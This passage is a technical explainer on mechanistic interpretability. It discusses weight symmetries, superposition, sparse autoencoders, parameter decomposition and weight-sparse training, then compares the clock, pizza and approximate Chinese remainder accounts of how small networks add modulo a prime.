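On the input (1, 1), h₂ is now 10 instead of 1, and it still subtracts 2 from the output neuron's sum. The outputs for the other inputs don't change either. Any positive factor a would work, because ReLU(az) = a × ReLU(z). Ranking neurons by their incoming weights, or by how strongly they fire, would therefore place h₂ differently in two networks that compute the same function.

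The residual stream of a transformer allows a larger change. Suppose the stream has two coordinates, an early layer writes (5, 0) to it, and a later neuron reads it with weights (1, 0). The neuron receives 5. Now rotate everything with the matrix

```
R =  0.6  −0.8
     0.8   0.6
```

The early layer now writes (3, 4), and the neuron's reading weights become (0.6, 0.8). The neuron still receives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. If all the weights that read from or write to the stream rotate together, the model computes the same function, although the normalisation steps in many transformers need a matching adjustment. The rotation spreads the signal from one coordinate across two, so the architecture doesn't make a single coordinate of the stream a meaningful unit.

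The neurons inside an MLP layer are different, because ReLU acts on each one separately. Two neurons that receive (0, 5) output (0, 5). If we rotate their inputs first, they receive (−4, 3) and output (0, 3), and rotating back gives (2.4, 1.8) rather than (0, 5). The result depends on the choice of axes, which is a reason to examine neurons before residual coordinates, although it doesn't guarantee that each neuron has one meaning.

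Attention heads have a similar freedom in their queries and keys. If x is the vector of the token a head writes to and y that of a token it may read from, the head multiplies the query W_Q x by the key W_K y:

score = (W_Q x) · (W_K y) = xᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)y

If queries and keys are single numbers, query and key weights of 4 and 3 give the same scores as weights of 2 and 6, since both products are 12. With longer vectors, many more pairs of matrices share a product. Elhage and colleagues therefore read the product W_QᵀW_K, which determines where the head attends, instead of either matrix alone. For the same reason, they read the product of the output and value matrices, W_O W_V, which determines what the head adds to the stream when it attends to a token.

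Both products still depend on the stream's axes. One can remove this dependence by also multiplying by the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and, on the output side, by the matrix that turns vectors into predictions. For W_O W_V, the result is a table whose rows and columns correspond to tokens. Each entry gives the direct effect of attending to one token on the score for predicting another.

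The weight grids for the curve detectors are also products. Olah and colleagues computed them by multiplying two consecutive sets of weights, and they note that this ignores a ReLU in between, so the grids are approximate. The attention products are exact when no further operation comes between a head's queries and keys.

### More features than neurons

InceptionV1 also contains a polysemantic neuron, meaning one that responds to several unrelated things, in this case cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to activate it showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which Olah and colleagues took as evidence that it was not detecting some subtle visual property shared by cats and cars. Polysemantic neurons make circuits much harder to read. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

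The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space. The directions cannot all be at right angles, so the features interfere with one another. A small example has three features and two neurons, with the directions a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87) and c = (−0.5, −0.87), spaced evenly around a circle. To read a feature, we multiply the activations by its direction, add up the results and apply ReLU:

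| Features present | Activations | Reading for a | Reading for b | Reading for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a and b | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| a, b and c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature that appears alone is recovered exactly, because its interference with the other features is negative and ReLU removes it. Two features together are recovered at half strength, and all three together cancel out. The arrangement is useful only if features rarely occur together, which is plausible for language, where most concepts are absent from most sentences. Each neuron responds to more than one feature. The first, for example, takes the value 1 for a and −0.5 for b or c.

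### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features are directions, a researcher who wants to use them as units has to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network trained to do this. It takes an activation vector x from the model, computes a longer vector z that is mostly zeros, and tries to rebuild x from it:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is a latent, and the corresponding column of W_dec is that latent's direction. In the standard version, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents' values and λ sets the strength of the penalty on it. Another version, TopK, keeps the k largest latents and sets the others to zero. Researchers then treat the latents as candidate features.

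A transcoder has a similar design but predicts a layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding one set of activations. Each latent reads from one direction and writes to another, much like a neuron, so researchers can follow connections between latents through a model. Attribution graphs of large language models depend on following these connections.

The drawback of a transcoder is that it replaces the layer with a different function. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) that this makes it hard to trace an explanation back to the model's own weights, and so hard to work out which weights to edit or how the model will behave on unfamiliar kinds of text.

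Checking whether a sparse autoencoder has found the right directions is also hard, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore trained four kinds of autoencoder on artificial activations, made from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, but the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong directions.

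Retraining an autoencoder with a new random seed gives some evidence about real activations. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of the features in an autoencoder with 512 latents had a match in another that differed only in its seed. With 32,768 latents, the share fell to 54.5%. If nearly half the units depend on the seed, a circuit built from them may depend on it too.

### Interpretable features from a random network

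In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and, as a control, on copies of these models with random weights. The random copies have learned nothing, so their features shouldn't look learned.

To score a feature, a language model wrote a description of it from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to judge whether tokens marked in new examples really activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while in smaller models the trained versions scored noticeably higher. Scores fell to nearly chance only in a further control, where the Pythia model received fresh random noise in place of each token, so that even repeated words had different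 inputs.

Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in random models most features even there responded to only one token or a few. This may explain the high scores, because "activates on the word *file*" is an easy description to write and to check. A random network passes on information about which token it received, and an autoencoder can find that information even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores do not prove that an autoencoder has found learned features, but they state that they are not claiming autoencoders find nothing more in trained models.

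One commenter gave a similar explanation in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a LessWrong thread on the doubts about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The commenter also noted that a sample in the paper showed three features from the random model, all of them single-token features, and that Anthropic had run a random-weights control on a one-layer model in 2023. That control also produced many single-token features, but Anthropic's researchers could make little sense of the others and concluded that training had created richer structure.

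Other tests do separate trained from random models. *SAEBench* (2025) compared autoencoders on trained and untrained versions of Pythia-1B, and the trained version did much better on most measures that use labelled concepts. The untrained version did better on one, which tests whether removing a concept's latents disrupts a probe for that concept and leaves other probes alone. The comparison is hard to interpret in either direction because probes on the untrained model were much less accurate to begin with.

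*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found high description scores on a random GPT-2 as well, but the features did not recur when the autoencoder was trained with another seed. It proposes stability across seeds as an additional test. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) instead looks for features in the model's raw dimensions, without training an autoencoder. On random versions of two models, none of 175 candidate features reached the threshold for discovery, and on a third, 11 did.

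Korznikov and colleagues restricted parts of an autoencoder to random values and compared it with a fully trained one on activations from trained language models. The restricted versions scored 0.87 against the fully trained autoencoder's 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for finding known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits to the model. In one of these versions, each latent's direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This still leaves room for learning, because a direction at that limit has a learned part 0.6 times its full length. But the results suggest that the usual scores, including one based on intervention, can't show that a particular set of latents is the right one.

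### Splitting the weights into components

The methods so far divide up activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed dividing up the weights instead, because that is where training stores what a network learns. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), splits the full list of weights into components, each a list as long as the original. The components should add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible.

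The reason for using few components at a time is easiest to see in a single matrix:

```
2  1     1.5  1.5      0.5  −0.5
1  2  =  1.5  1.5  +  −0.5   0.5
```

On the input (1, 1), the matrix outputs (3, 3). The first component on the right gives (3, 3) and the second gives zero, so we can remove the second without changing the output. On (1, −1), the first gives zero and we can remove that one. If we had split the matrix into its two rows, both inputs would need both components. But if the inputs were always (1, 0) or (0, 1), splitting the matrix into columns would be best. The choice of components therefore depends on the data as well as the weights, and a decomposition found on one kind of text may use more components per input than necessary on another.

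APD starts with arbitrary components and trains them. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then runs the network with only the top contributors and adjusts them so that the output matches the original network's. Other terms in the training objective keep the sum of the components close to the original weights and penalise components that use more directions or layers than necessary.

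Braun and colleagues tested APD on three toy networks whose mechanisms they knew. One stored features in superposition, one computed more functions than it had neurons, and one spread its functions over several layers. APD recovered the mechanisms in all three with small errors. Its main drawback is its memory use, because every component is as large as the network. It also relies on gradient estimates of importance, which can be wrong.

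*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduces memory use by splitting each weight matrix into subcomponents that each read from one direction and write to one direction, so each can be stored as two vectors. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), the method also learns to predict which subcomponents matter on a given input, instead of always keeping a fixed number of top contributors. It tests these predictions by partly removing random combinations of the subcomponents predicted to be unimportant.

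Random removals can still miss problems. Suppose two subcomponents add 5 and −5 to the same quantity. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the result. With thousands of subcomponents, random removals may rarely produce the most damaging combination. Bushnaq and colleagues' method, adversarial parameter decomposition, searches for damaging combinations during training and adjusts the subcomponents to withstand them. They used it on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

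They report that its subcomponents were about as interpretable as transcoder latents and less prone to feature splitting, where one feature breaks into several narrower ones. In the attention layers, subcomponents usually spanned several heads. For example, a query subcomponent that responds to certain forms of the verb "to be" interacts with a key subcomponent to detect the word "it" before the verb. A circuit diagram with whole heads as its units would split this operation across several heads, each of which also does other things.

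Bushnaq and colleagues also traced how the model closes brackets and chooses between "his" and "her", and they edited some weights by hand to change how it predicts words for emotions. A successful edit is better evidence for a unit than a plausible description, because it depends on what the weights do. But the model is tiny by current standards. They also note that calling the components a real network's "ground truth" mechanisms assumes that the network has such mechanisms.

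### Training a model to have readable parts

Gao and colleagues train a model whose weights are easier to interpret, so they don't need to decompose it once it is finished. After each training step, they keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduce the number they keep, until only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models.

Sparsity also makes it harder to rotate the residual stream. In the earlier example, rotation changes the reading weights from (1, 0), which has one non-zero number, to (0.6, 0.8), which has two. Most rotations would push the number of non-zero weights over a strict limit, so the coordinates of a sparse model are less arbitrary than those of an ordinary one.

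To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a Python snippet. For each task, they trained a mask that keeps or deletes each node, balancing accuracy against circuit size. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary model that predicted text equally well, but interpreting one by hand still took about a day.

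The string-closing circuit is unusually self-contained. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and it uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues think that someone could have found it by following connections, without starting from a task. They are less hopeful about the bracket counter, whose main components have 283 connections. Some nodes are still polysemantic, especially in the circuits for harder tasks.

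Making a sparse model wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both its predictions and its circuits. However, Gao and colleagues have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability. Sparse models also need far more computing power than ordinary ones, so the researchers don't expect to train a frontier model this way.

The mask is another possible source of error, because choosing which nodes to keep is itself a kind of training. In the discussion of a LessWrong critique, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, one participant notes that applying similar masks to a network with random weights can also produce good results on image tasks. Another replies that you will find a usable screw if you search through enough randomly shaped pieces of metal, but that this doesn't mean you can't learn about a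 real screw's purpose from its shape.

The objection weakens the evidence from circuits that work when everything else is frozen. It has less force against the bracket counter's predictions, because Gao and colleagues confirmed them in the full model, with no mask. As the circuit had led them to expect, the model failed on long lists, and it closed a flat list as if it were nested when an earlier comment in the code contained unmatched opening brackets.

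To learn about ordinary models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. They then changed one node in the sparse model and used the bridges to translate the change into the dense model. Changing the node for the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. Changing a node that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The dense model therefore seems to use information that corresponds at least roughly to these nodes, though it may compute it by different steps.

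## Evidence from weights: how small networks add modulo a prime

Addition modulo p is the task whose algorithm researchers have read from weights in the most detail. It works like ordinary addition, except that the count returns to 0 when it reaches p. Clocks add hours modulo 12, so three hours after 10 is 1. Modulo 7, 3 + 6 is 2, because 9 is 2 more than 7. Questions about months and weekdays can require the same kind of addition, and according to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B answers them with the circuit it uses for ordinary sums.

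Most of the research is on much smaller networks that only add modulo a prime p. They receive each number as an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input indicates that 4 comes after 3. With p = 113 there are only 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, so researchers can check a proposed algorithm on all of them.

### From numbers to angles

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer to add modulo 113, and worked out its algorithm from the weights. The algorithm places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, p is the modulus, and k is a whole number called the frequency. With p = 7, consecutive numbers are a seventh of a turn apart when k = 1 and two sevenths apart when k = 2.

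The network represents a by the point (cos wa, sin wa), and b in the same way. It then adds the two angles:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally it gives each possible answer c a score, called a logit, and the highest logit wins:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine is largest when its angle is a whole number of turns, which happens here only if c is the correct answer. The network doesn't have to subtract p, because a full turn around the circle leads back to the same point.

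For a = 3, b = 6 and p = 7, the logits are:

| c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With frequency 1 alone, the correct answer, 2, scores 0.38 higher than its neighbours 1 and 3. On the frequency-2 circle, the neighbours of 2 are 5 and 6, so different wrong answers score well, and adding the two frequencies raises the margin to 1.60. Combining frequencies matters more for larger moduli, since a single frequency gives a margin of only 0.0015 modulo 113. Nanda and colleagues' network uses five frequencies, which would give a margin of 2.4 if all five had equal weight.

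### Four lines of evidence from one transformer

The network had 512 neurons in its MLP layer and trained on 30% of the possible pairs. It soon memorised these but failed on the rest. Its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

Nanda and colleagues first applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the weights that turn numbers into vectors. These weights contained sizeable waves at only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later layers made significant use of five of them (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The attention scores and neuron activations they plotted were also periodic. Such a regular pattern is unlikely to be an accident, but it shows only how the network represents numbers, not what it does with them.

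The output weights are more informative. The matrix that turns the 512 neuron activations into 113 logits has a rank of approximately 10, out of a possible 113, so it effectively uses only ten directions in the activations. These are a cosine and a sine direction for each of the five frequencies, and they reproduce the matrix with an error below 0.55% of its size. Nanda and colleagues projected the activations onto these directions and found the quantities the algorithm requires, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), which explained 93 to 98% of the variance in each direction. A weighted sum of the five cosines cos(w(a + b − c)) explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

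For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula built from sines and cosines of a single frequency, multiplied together at most two at a time, explained over 85% of the variance. The output weights of each of these neurons consisted almost entirely of the same frequency, so the layer processes the five frequencies in nearly separate circuits.

Ablations then tested whether the network depends on this structure. Replacing the 433 neurons' activations with the values from the formulas raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from assigning equal probability to all 113 answers.

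This is much better evidence than a probe or an ablation alone could give. Nanda and colleagues named the variables, found them in the activations, read the final step directly from the weights, and showed that the network needs these parts and little else. The evidence for the middle step is weaker. The inputs are represented as points on circles, and cos(w(a + b)) comes out of the MLP layer, but the products that combine the two angles could arise in the attention layer, the MLP layer or partly in each.

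### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the clock and described a rival, the pizza, that differs in the middle step. The pizza algorithm starts from the same circle, but takes the midpoint of the two points instead of adding their angles. Modulo 7 and with frequency 1, four pairs have the sum 2:

| Pair | Midpoint | Distance from centre |
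|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | (0.62, 0.78) | 1.00 |
| 4 and 5 | (−0.56, −0.70) | 0.90 |
| 0 and 2 | (0.39, 0.49) | 0.62 |
| 3 and 6 | (−0.14, −0.17) | 0.22 |

All four midpoints lie on one line through the centre of the circle. Each of the other answers has its own line, so the network can find the answer by checking which line is closest to the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

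Two of the midpoints are on the opposite side of the centre from the other two, so the network has to give the same answer for both ends of a line. It can do this with an absolute value, which two ReLU neurons can compute, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The clock algorithm instead requires multiplication, which attention can perform because a head multiplies a value by an attention weight, and both can depend on the input.

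The two algorithms give these logits for each frequency:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 3 and 6 it is only |cos(3π/7)|, about 0.22, because they are almost opposite each other on the circle. This reduces the frequency-1 margin from 0.38 to 0.08. On the frequency-2 circle they are neighbours, so the factor is 0.90. The two frequencies together give a margin of 0.76.

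Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers that add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. In the other, they fixed the attention to give the two numbers equal weight, which prevents the attention layer from multiplying. They used two measures to distinguish the algorithms.

Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the vectors for a and b. It is the cosine similarity between the two gradients, averaged over many combinations of a, b and c. A pizza network adds the vectors first, so a small change to either has the same effect and the score should be close to 100%. In a clock network, the effect of changing a's vector depends on b. The score was 99.4% for the network with fixed attention and 33.4% for the ordinary one.

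Distance irrelevance measures how little the logit of the correct answer depends on the difference a − b. It is the standard deviation of this logit among inputs with the same difference, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all inputs. In a pizza network the difference largely determines the logit, so distance irrelevance should be low. It was 0.17 with fixed attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues identify pizza networks by their low distance irrelevance, and use high gradient symmetricity mainly to rule out a clock.

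They also tested the networks with only some of the circles left in their input vectors. With a single circle, the network with fixed attention got 32.8% of its answers right and failed completely at certain values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. The formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits of these single-circle versions. With three circles, the fixed-attention network got 91.4% right and the ordinary network got 100%.

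The clock formula explained 75% of the variance in the same logits, although by every other test the network was not a clock. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with artificial logits. The clock formula's cosines explained 81% of the variance in logits made from the pizza formula, and the pizza formula's terms explained 81% of the variance in logits made from the clock formula. A formula can therefore explain much of the variance in a network's logits even if the network uses a different algorithm. Nanda and colleagues' 95% is higher than a pure pizza would allow, so their network's logits were probably more like a clock's, but this doesn't show how the network computed them.

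Zhong and colleagues then trained many transformers with attention between fixed and ordinary. Pizzas dominated when attention was weak and clocks when it was strong, and wider networks needed stronger attention to become clocks. Some networks may combine the two, with a clock on one circle and a pizza on another. Many networks fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task passed a strict test for circular input vectors, compared with 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work.

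### The difference a phase makes

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gave an explicit formula for the weights of a network that adds without any attention. Each neuron has one frequency and two phases, φ₁ and φ₂, which shift its waves along. It adds a wave in a to a wave in b and squares the total:

(cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂))²

Multiplying this out gives, among other terms, 2 cos(wa + φ₁) cos(wb + φ₂), which equals

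cos(w(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂) + cos(w(a − b) + φ₁ − φ₂)

Squaring thus performs the multiplication used in the clock algorithm. The neuron's output weight for the answer c is cos(wc + φ₁ + φ₂). When the network sums the outputs of many neurons with different phases, the terms that depend on a + b − c reinforce one another and the rest largely cancel. Gromov found that networks trained from random weights learned nearly the same relation between input and output phases.

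The formula also shows how close the clock and the pizza are. If the two phases in each neuron are independent, the total over many neurons is proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), the clock's logit. If each neuron uses the same phase for both inputs, other terms survive and the total becomes proportional to

cos²(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the pizza's logit with its extra factor squared. With ReLU instead of squaring, the factor is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, as in the pizza formula. Neurons that perform the same operation can therefore produce either kind of logit, depending on their phases.

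A network that adds the two input vectors before its first layer passes both through the same weights, so each neuron must have the same phase for both inputs. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained such a network with 512 ReLU neurons to add modulo 23. Each neuron ended up with one frequency, all 11 possible frequencies appeared, and each neuron's output phase was twice its input phase, as Gromov's relation requires. The phases were spread evenly around the circle, so the neurons' individual errors cancelled, which the paper describes as a majority vote.

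There are also proofs that weights of this form are enough to add correctly. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with cosine weights and random phases gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the network gets wider. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves a similar result for idealised networks built from cosines or from square waves, which jump between two values, so the exact shape of the wave is not essential. Finding out whether a particular trained network has such weights still requires measurements like those of Nanda and He.

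### An approximate Chinese remainder scheme

If clocks and pizzas differ only in details, a more abstract description might cover both. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) propose one based on the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, if n is a product of numbers, no two of which share a prime factor, then a number's remainders on division by them determine its remainder on division by n. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, and 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. One can therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately and combining the results.

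A prime has no such factors, so the theorem gives no shortcut for it. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use an approximate version of it. Each frequency picks out a group of answers that lie close together on its circle, which they call an approximate coset. The correct answer is the one that belongs to every group. In the example with 3 and 6 modulo 7, frequency 1 gives positive logits to 1, 2 and 3, and frequency 2 gives them to 2, 5 and 6, so only the correct answer, 2, is in both groups.

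They also proved that if a network draws its frequencies at random, the number it needs for a good margin grows only with the logarithm of n. For n = 113, their bound implies that eight random frequencies have at least an even chance of putting the correct answer 2.4 ahead of all others. The five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network would reach that margin if weighted equally, so the bound is of the right order but somewhat high.

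To test the account, McCracken and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, including both of Zhong and colleagues' designs, under many training settings. The total input to most first-layer neurons was close to a wave in a plus a wave in b. Replacing neurons with fitted waves left accuracy at 100% across much of the range of settings, although the deeper layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus n, but MLPs with a single hidden layer and no trainable input vectors learned about n/2 frequencies. McCracken and colleagues do not know why adding a layer or trainable vectors changes the number of frequencies.

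McCracken and colleagues' neuron fits describe the input to the ReLU as a sum of waves, whereas Nanda and colleagues needed products of waves to describe activations after the ReLU. Both descriptions can be true of one neuron, because a non-linear function turns a sum of waves into products, as in Gromov's formula.

The older Fourier account also predicts most of these results. The best evidence specifically for the remainder scheme comes from a modulus that is not prime. With n = 66, all the designs preferred frequencies that share a factor with 66, for which the approximate groups become the exact ones in the theorem. The Fourier account alone does not explain this preference.

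McCracken and colleagues present the scheme as a template that either the clock or the pizza circuit could fill in, much as a graph search can use different data structures. The scheme does not show that the two circuits are the same. They conjecture that similar groups will appear in networks trained on other kinds of group multiplication, such as combining permutations.

### The shape of a group of neurons

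In December 2025, largely the same researchers made a stronger claim in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They argue that the supposed clock and pizza networks do the same thing even at the middle step. They analyze all the first-layer neurons with a given frequency together, instead of fitting them one at a time. For each pair of numbers being added, they treat these neurons' inputs, before the ReLU, as the coordinates of a point. Modulo 59 there are 3,481 pairs, so each group of neurons gives 3,481 points, which form a shape.

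The shape the points form depends on the phases. If each neuron uses the same phase for both inputs, the points fill a disc, like the midpoints in the pizza algorithm. If the phases are independent, the points lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps the angles of a and b separate. The clock algorithm would give a circle, because only a + b matters after it adds the angles.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied this to the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, and both gave discs. In both networks, the group of neurons was also most active when a and b were close together, although Zhong and colleagues had treated dependence on a − b as the distinguishing feature of pizza networks.

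They then trained networks of four designs: transformers with fixed attention, transformers with ordinary attention, MLPs that add the two input vectors, and MLPs that receive them side by side. The main text reports 703 one-layer networks in total, but the appendix reports 703 of each design. For each neuron, they recorded which pair (a, b) activated it most, because matching phases put this pair at or near a = b. They compared the designs using a statistical distance that is 0 for identical distributions. The two kinds of transformer were 0.03 apart, while the side-by-side MLPs were 0.20 from the transformers with fixed attention and 0.17 from those with ordinary attention. They also analyzed networks with one to three layers, using 100 random seeds for each model. They found mostly discs in the first layer of every design except the side-by-side MLP, where they found a torus.

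They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. The discs are good evidence that the published "clock" network was not a pure clock, but the general conclusion is less secure.

Their theorem about discs and tori assumes that each neuron receives a wave in a plus a wave in b. A clock that multiplied in its attention layer would instead send the neurons a wave in a + b, so the theorem excludes clocks by assumption. The argument therefore depends on how well the assumption fits trained networks. It fits well on the whole, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues mention in their appendix that some neurons in transformers with ordinary attention also receive a wave in a + b. They describe the attention layer as a weak additional non-linearity.

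They also recalculated Zhong and colleagues' two measures, using all of the roughly 205,000 combinations of a, b and c for gradient symmetricity instead of a random 100. The two kinds of transformer overlapped, and neither measure always distinguished them. The measures could still be sound, because they are meant to classify trained networks, not designs, and a transformer with ordinary attention may well learn the pizza algorithm. The two designs were also 0.77 apart on gradient symmetricity, a difference listed as very strong in the paper's own table. That is hard to reconcile with the statement that the designs are very close on every measure. The results fit better with a mixture, in which transformers with ordinary attention mostly use the pizza algorithm but do some of the multiplication in the attention layer.

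### How fine a description two networks can share

Whether the clock and the pizza count as one algorithm depends partly on which outputs are compared. Suppose each network runs on 3 and 6 modulo 7 with frequency 1, and its combined signal for a + b is replaced with the one from a run on 1 and 1. Both pairs sum to 2 modulo 7, so neither network changes its answer. The clock's logits also stay the same, but the pizza's become about 4.5 times as large because the midpoint's distance from the centre rises from 0.22 to 1. An interchange intervention test would therefore accept the clock as a description of both networks if it compared only answers, but not if it compared logits.

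Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, proposes looking for what independently trained networks have in common. His method searches a layer for directions along which the activations vary a lot and that strongly affect the output. A small set of such directions is a core if keeping only them preserves performance and removing them reduces it to near chance.

Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers to add modulo 53, starting from different random weights. In each network's core, he fitted a matrix describing how adding 1 changes the activations. Once the networks had grokked, the matrices consisted of rotations, as the Fourier account predicts. This is independent support for the account, because the method does not assume waves or circles. However, the three networks used different frequencies.

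The frequencies also changed within a single network. Schiffman continued training with weight decay, which pushes all weights towards zero by penalising the sum of their squares, and the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50. The networks kept adding frequencies until they had nearly all of the 26 possible ones. The penalty is smaller when a network spreads the computation over more frequencies. Two equally useful frequencies at half strength give the same margin as one at full strength, with half the sum of squares. When Schiffman turned weight decay off after grokking, the cores stayed small.

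It seems more sensible to treat the frequencies as settings of one algorithm than as part of the algorithm itself. Otherwise, these networks would have changed algorithms many times while still answering correctly. But a description general enough to cover all these networks may be too general to distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm. Both formulas contain cos(w(a + b − c)), so we would expect to find rotations in either case.

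Schiffman's results on language models have a similar limit. In each of six models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, he found a single direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Keeping only this direction preserved subject-verb agreement, and reversing it made the wrong verb form more probable than the right one. The models therefore seem to share a variable, but this does not show that they compute it by the same steps.

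Sager and colleagues varied how many neurons a network uses for addition. They trained MLPs with 256 neurons in each of two hidden layers to add modulo 31. With standard training, the first layer had the equivalent of about 154 equally important neurons. When they rescaled the training signal to be equally strong for every neuron, the number rose to 254. They calculated these numbers from the sizes of the outgoing weights, which are an unreliable guide to a neuron's importance in a ReLU network. But the effects of removing neurons one at a time also became much more even with rescaling.

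They describe the two kinds of network as different circuits for the same algorithm. Both depend on a limited set of frequencies, and their distance irrelevance, between 0.976 and 0.990, rules out the pizza algorithm. That agrees with Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' results, since these MLPs receive their inputs side by side. The evidence that both use the same algorithm is incomplete, though. The clock's cosines explained 57% of the variance in the logits of the standard networks and 42% in the others, although the fitted cosines alone gave the right answer for every pair that the networks had not trained on.

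The finer differences matter for predicting what happens when a network changes. Sager and colleagues found that the networks with 254 effective neurons were more robust to the random deletion of neurons, while those with 154 learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using neurons that had been nearly unused. Zhong and colleagues' clock and pizza networks both added correctly when intact, but with only one circle left, the pizza failed at particular differences between its inputs and the clock did not.

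## Evidence from proofs: two rival algorithms for the same network

Researchers first reported the clock and pizza algorithms in networks of different designs. Two teams later trained networks of the same design on the same task and still disagreed about the algorithm. The task was to combine permutations, or rearrangements of a fixed number of objects. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks multiply matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, concluded that they track which sets of permutations, called cosets, the answer belongs to. A third team then proposed an account that covers both sets of findings, and tested it by using it to prove how accurate the networks are.

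### Rearranging three cards

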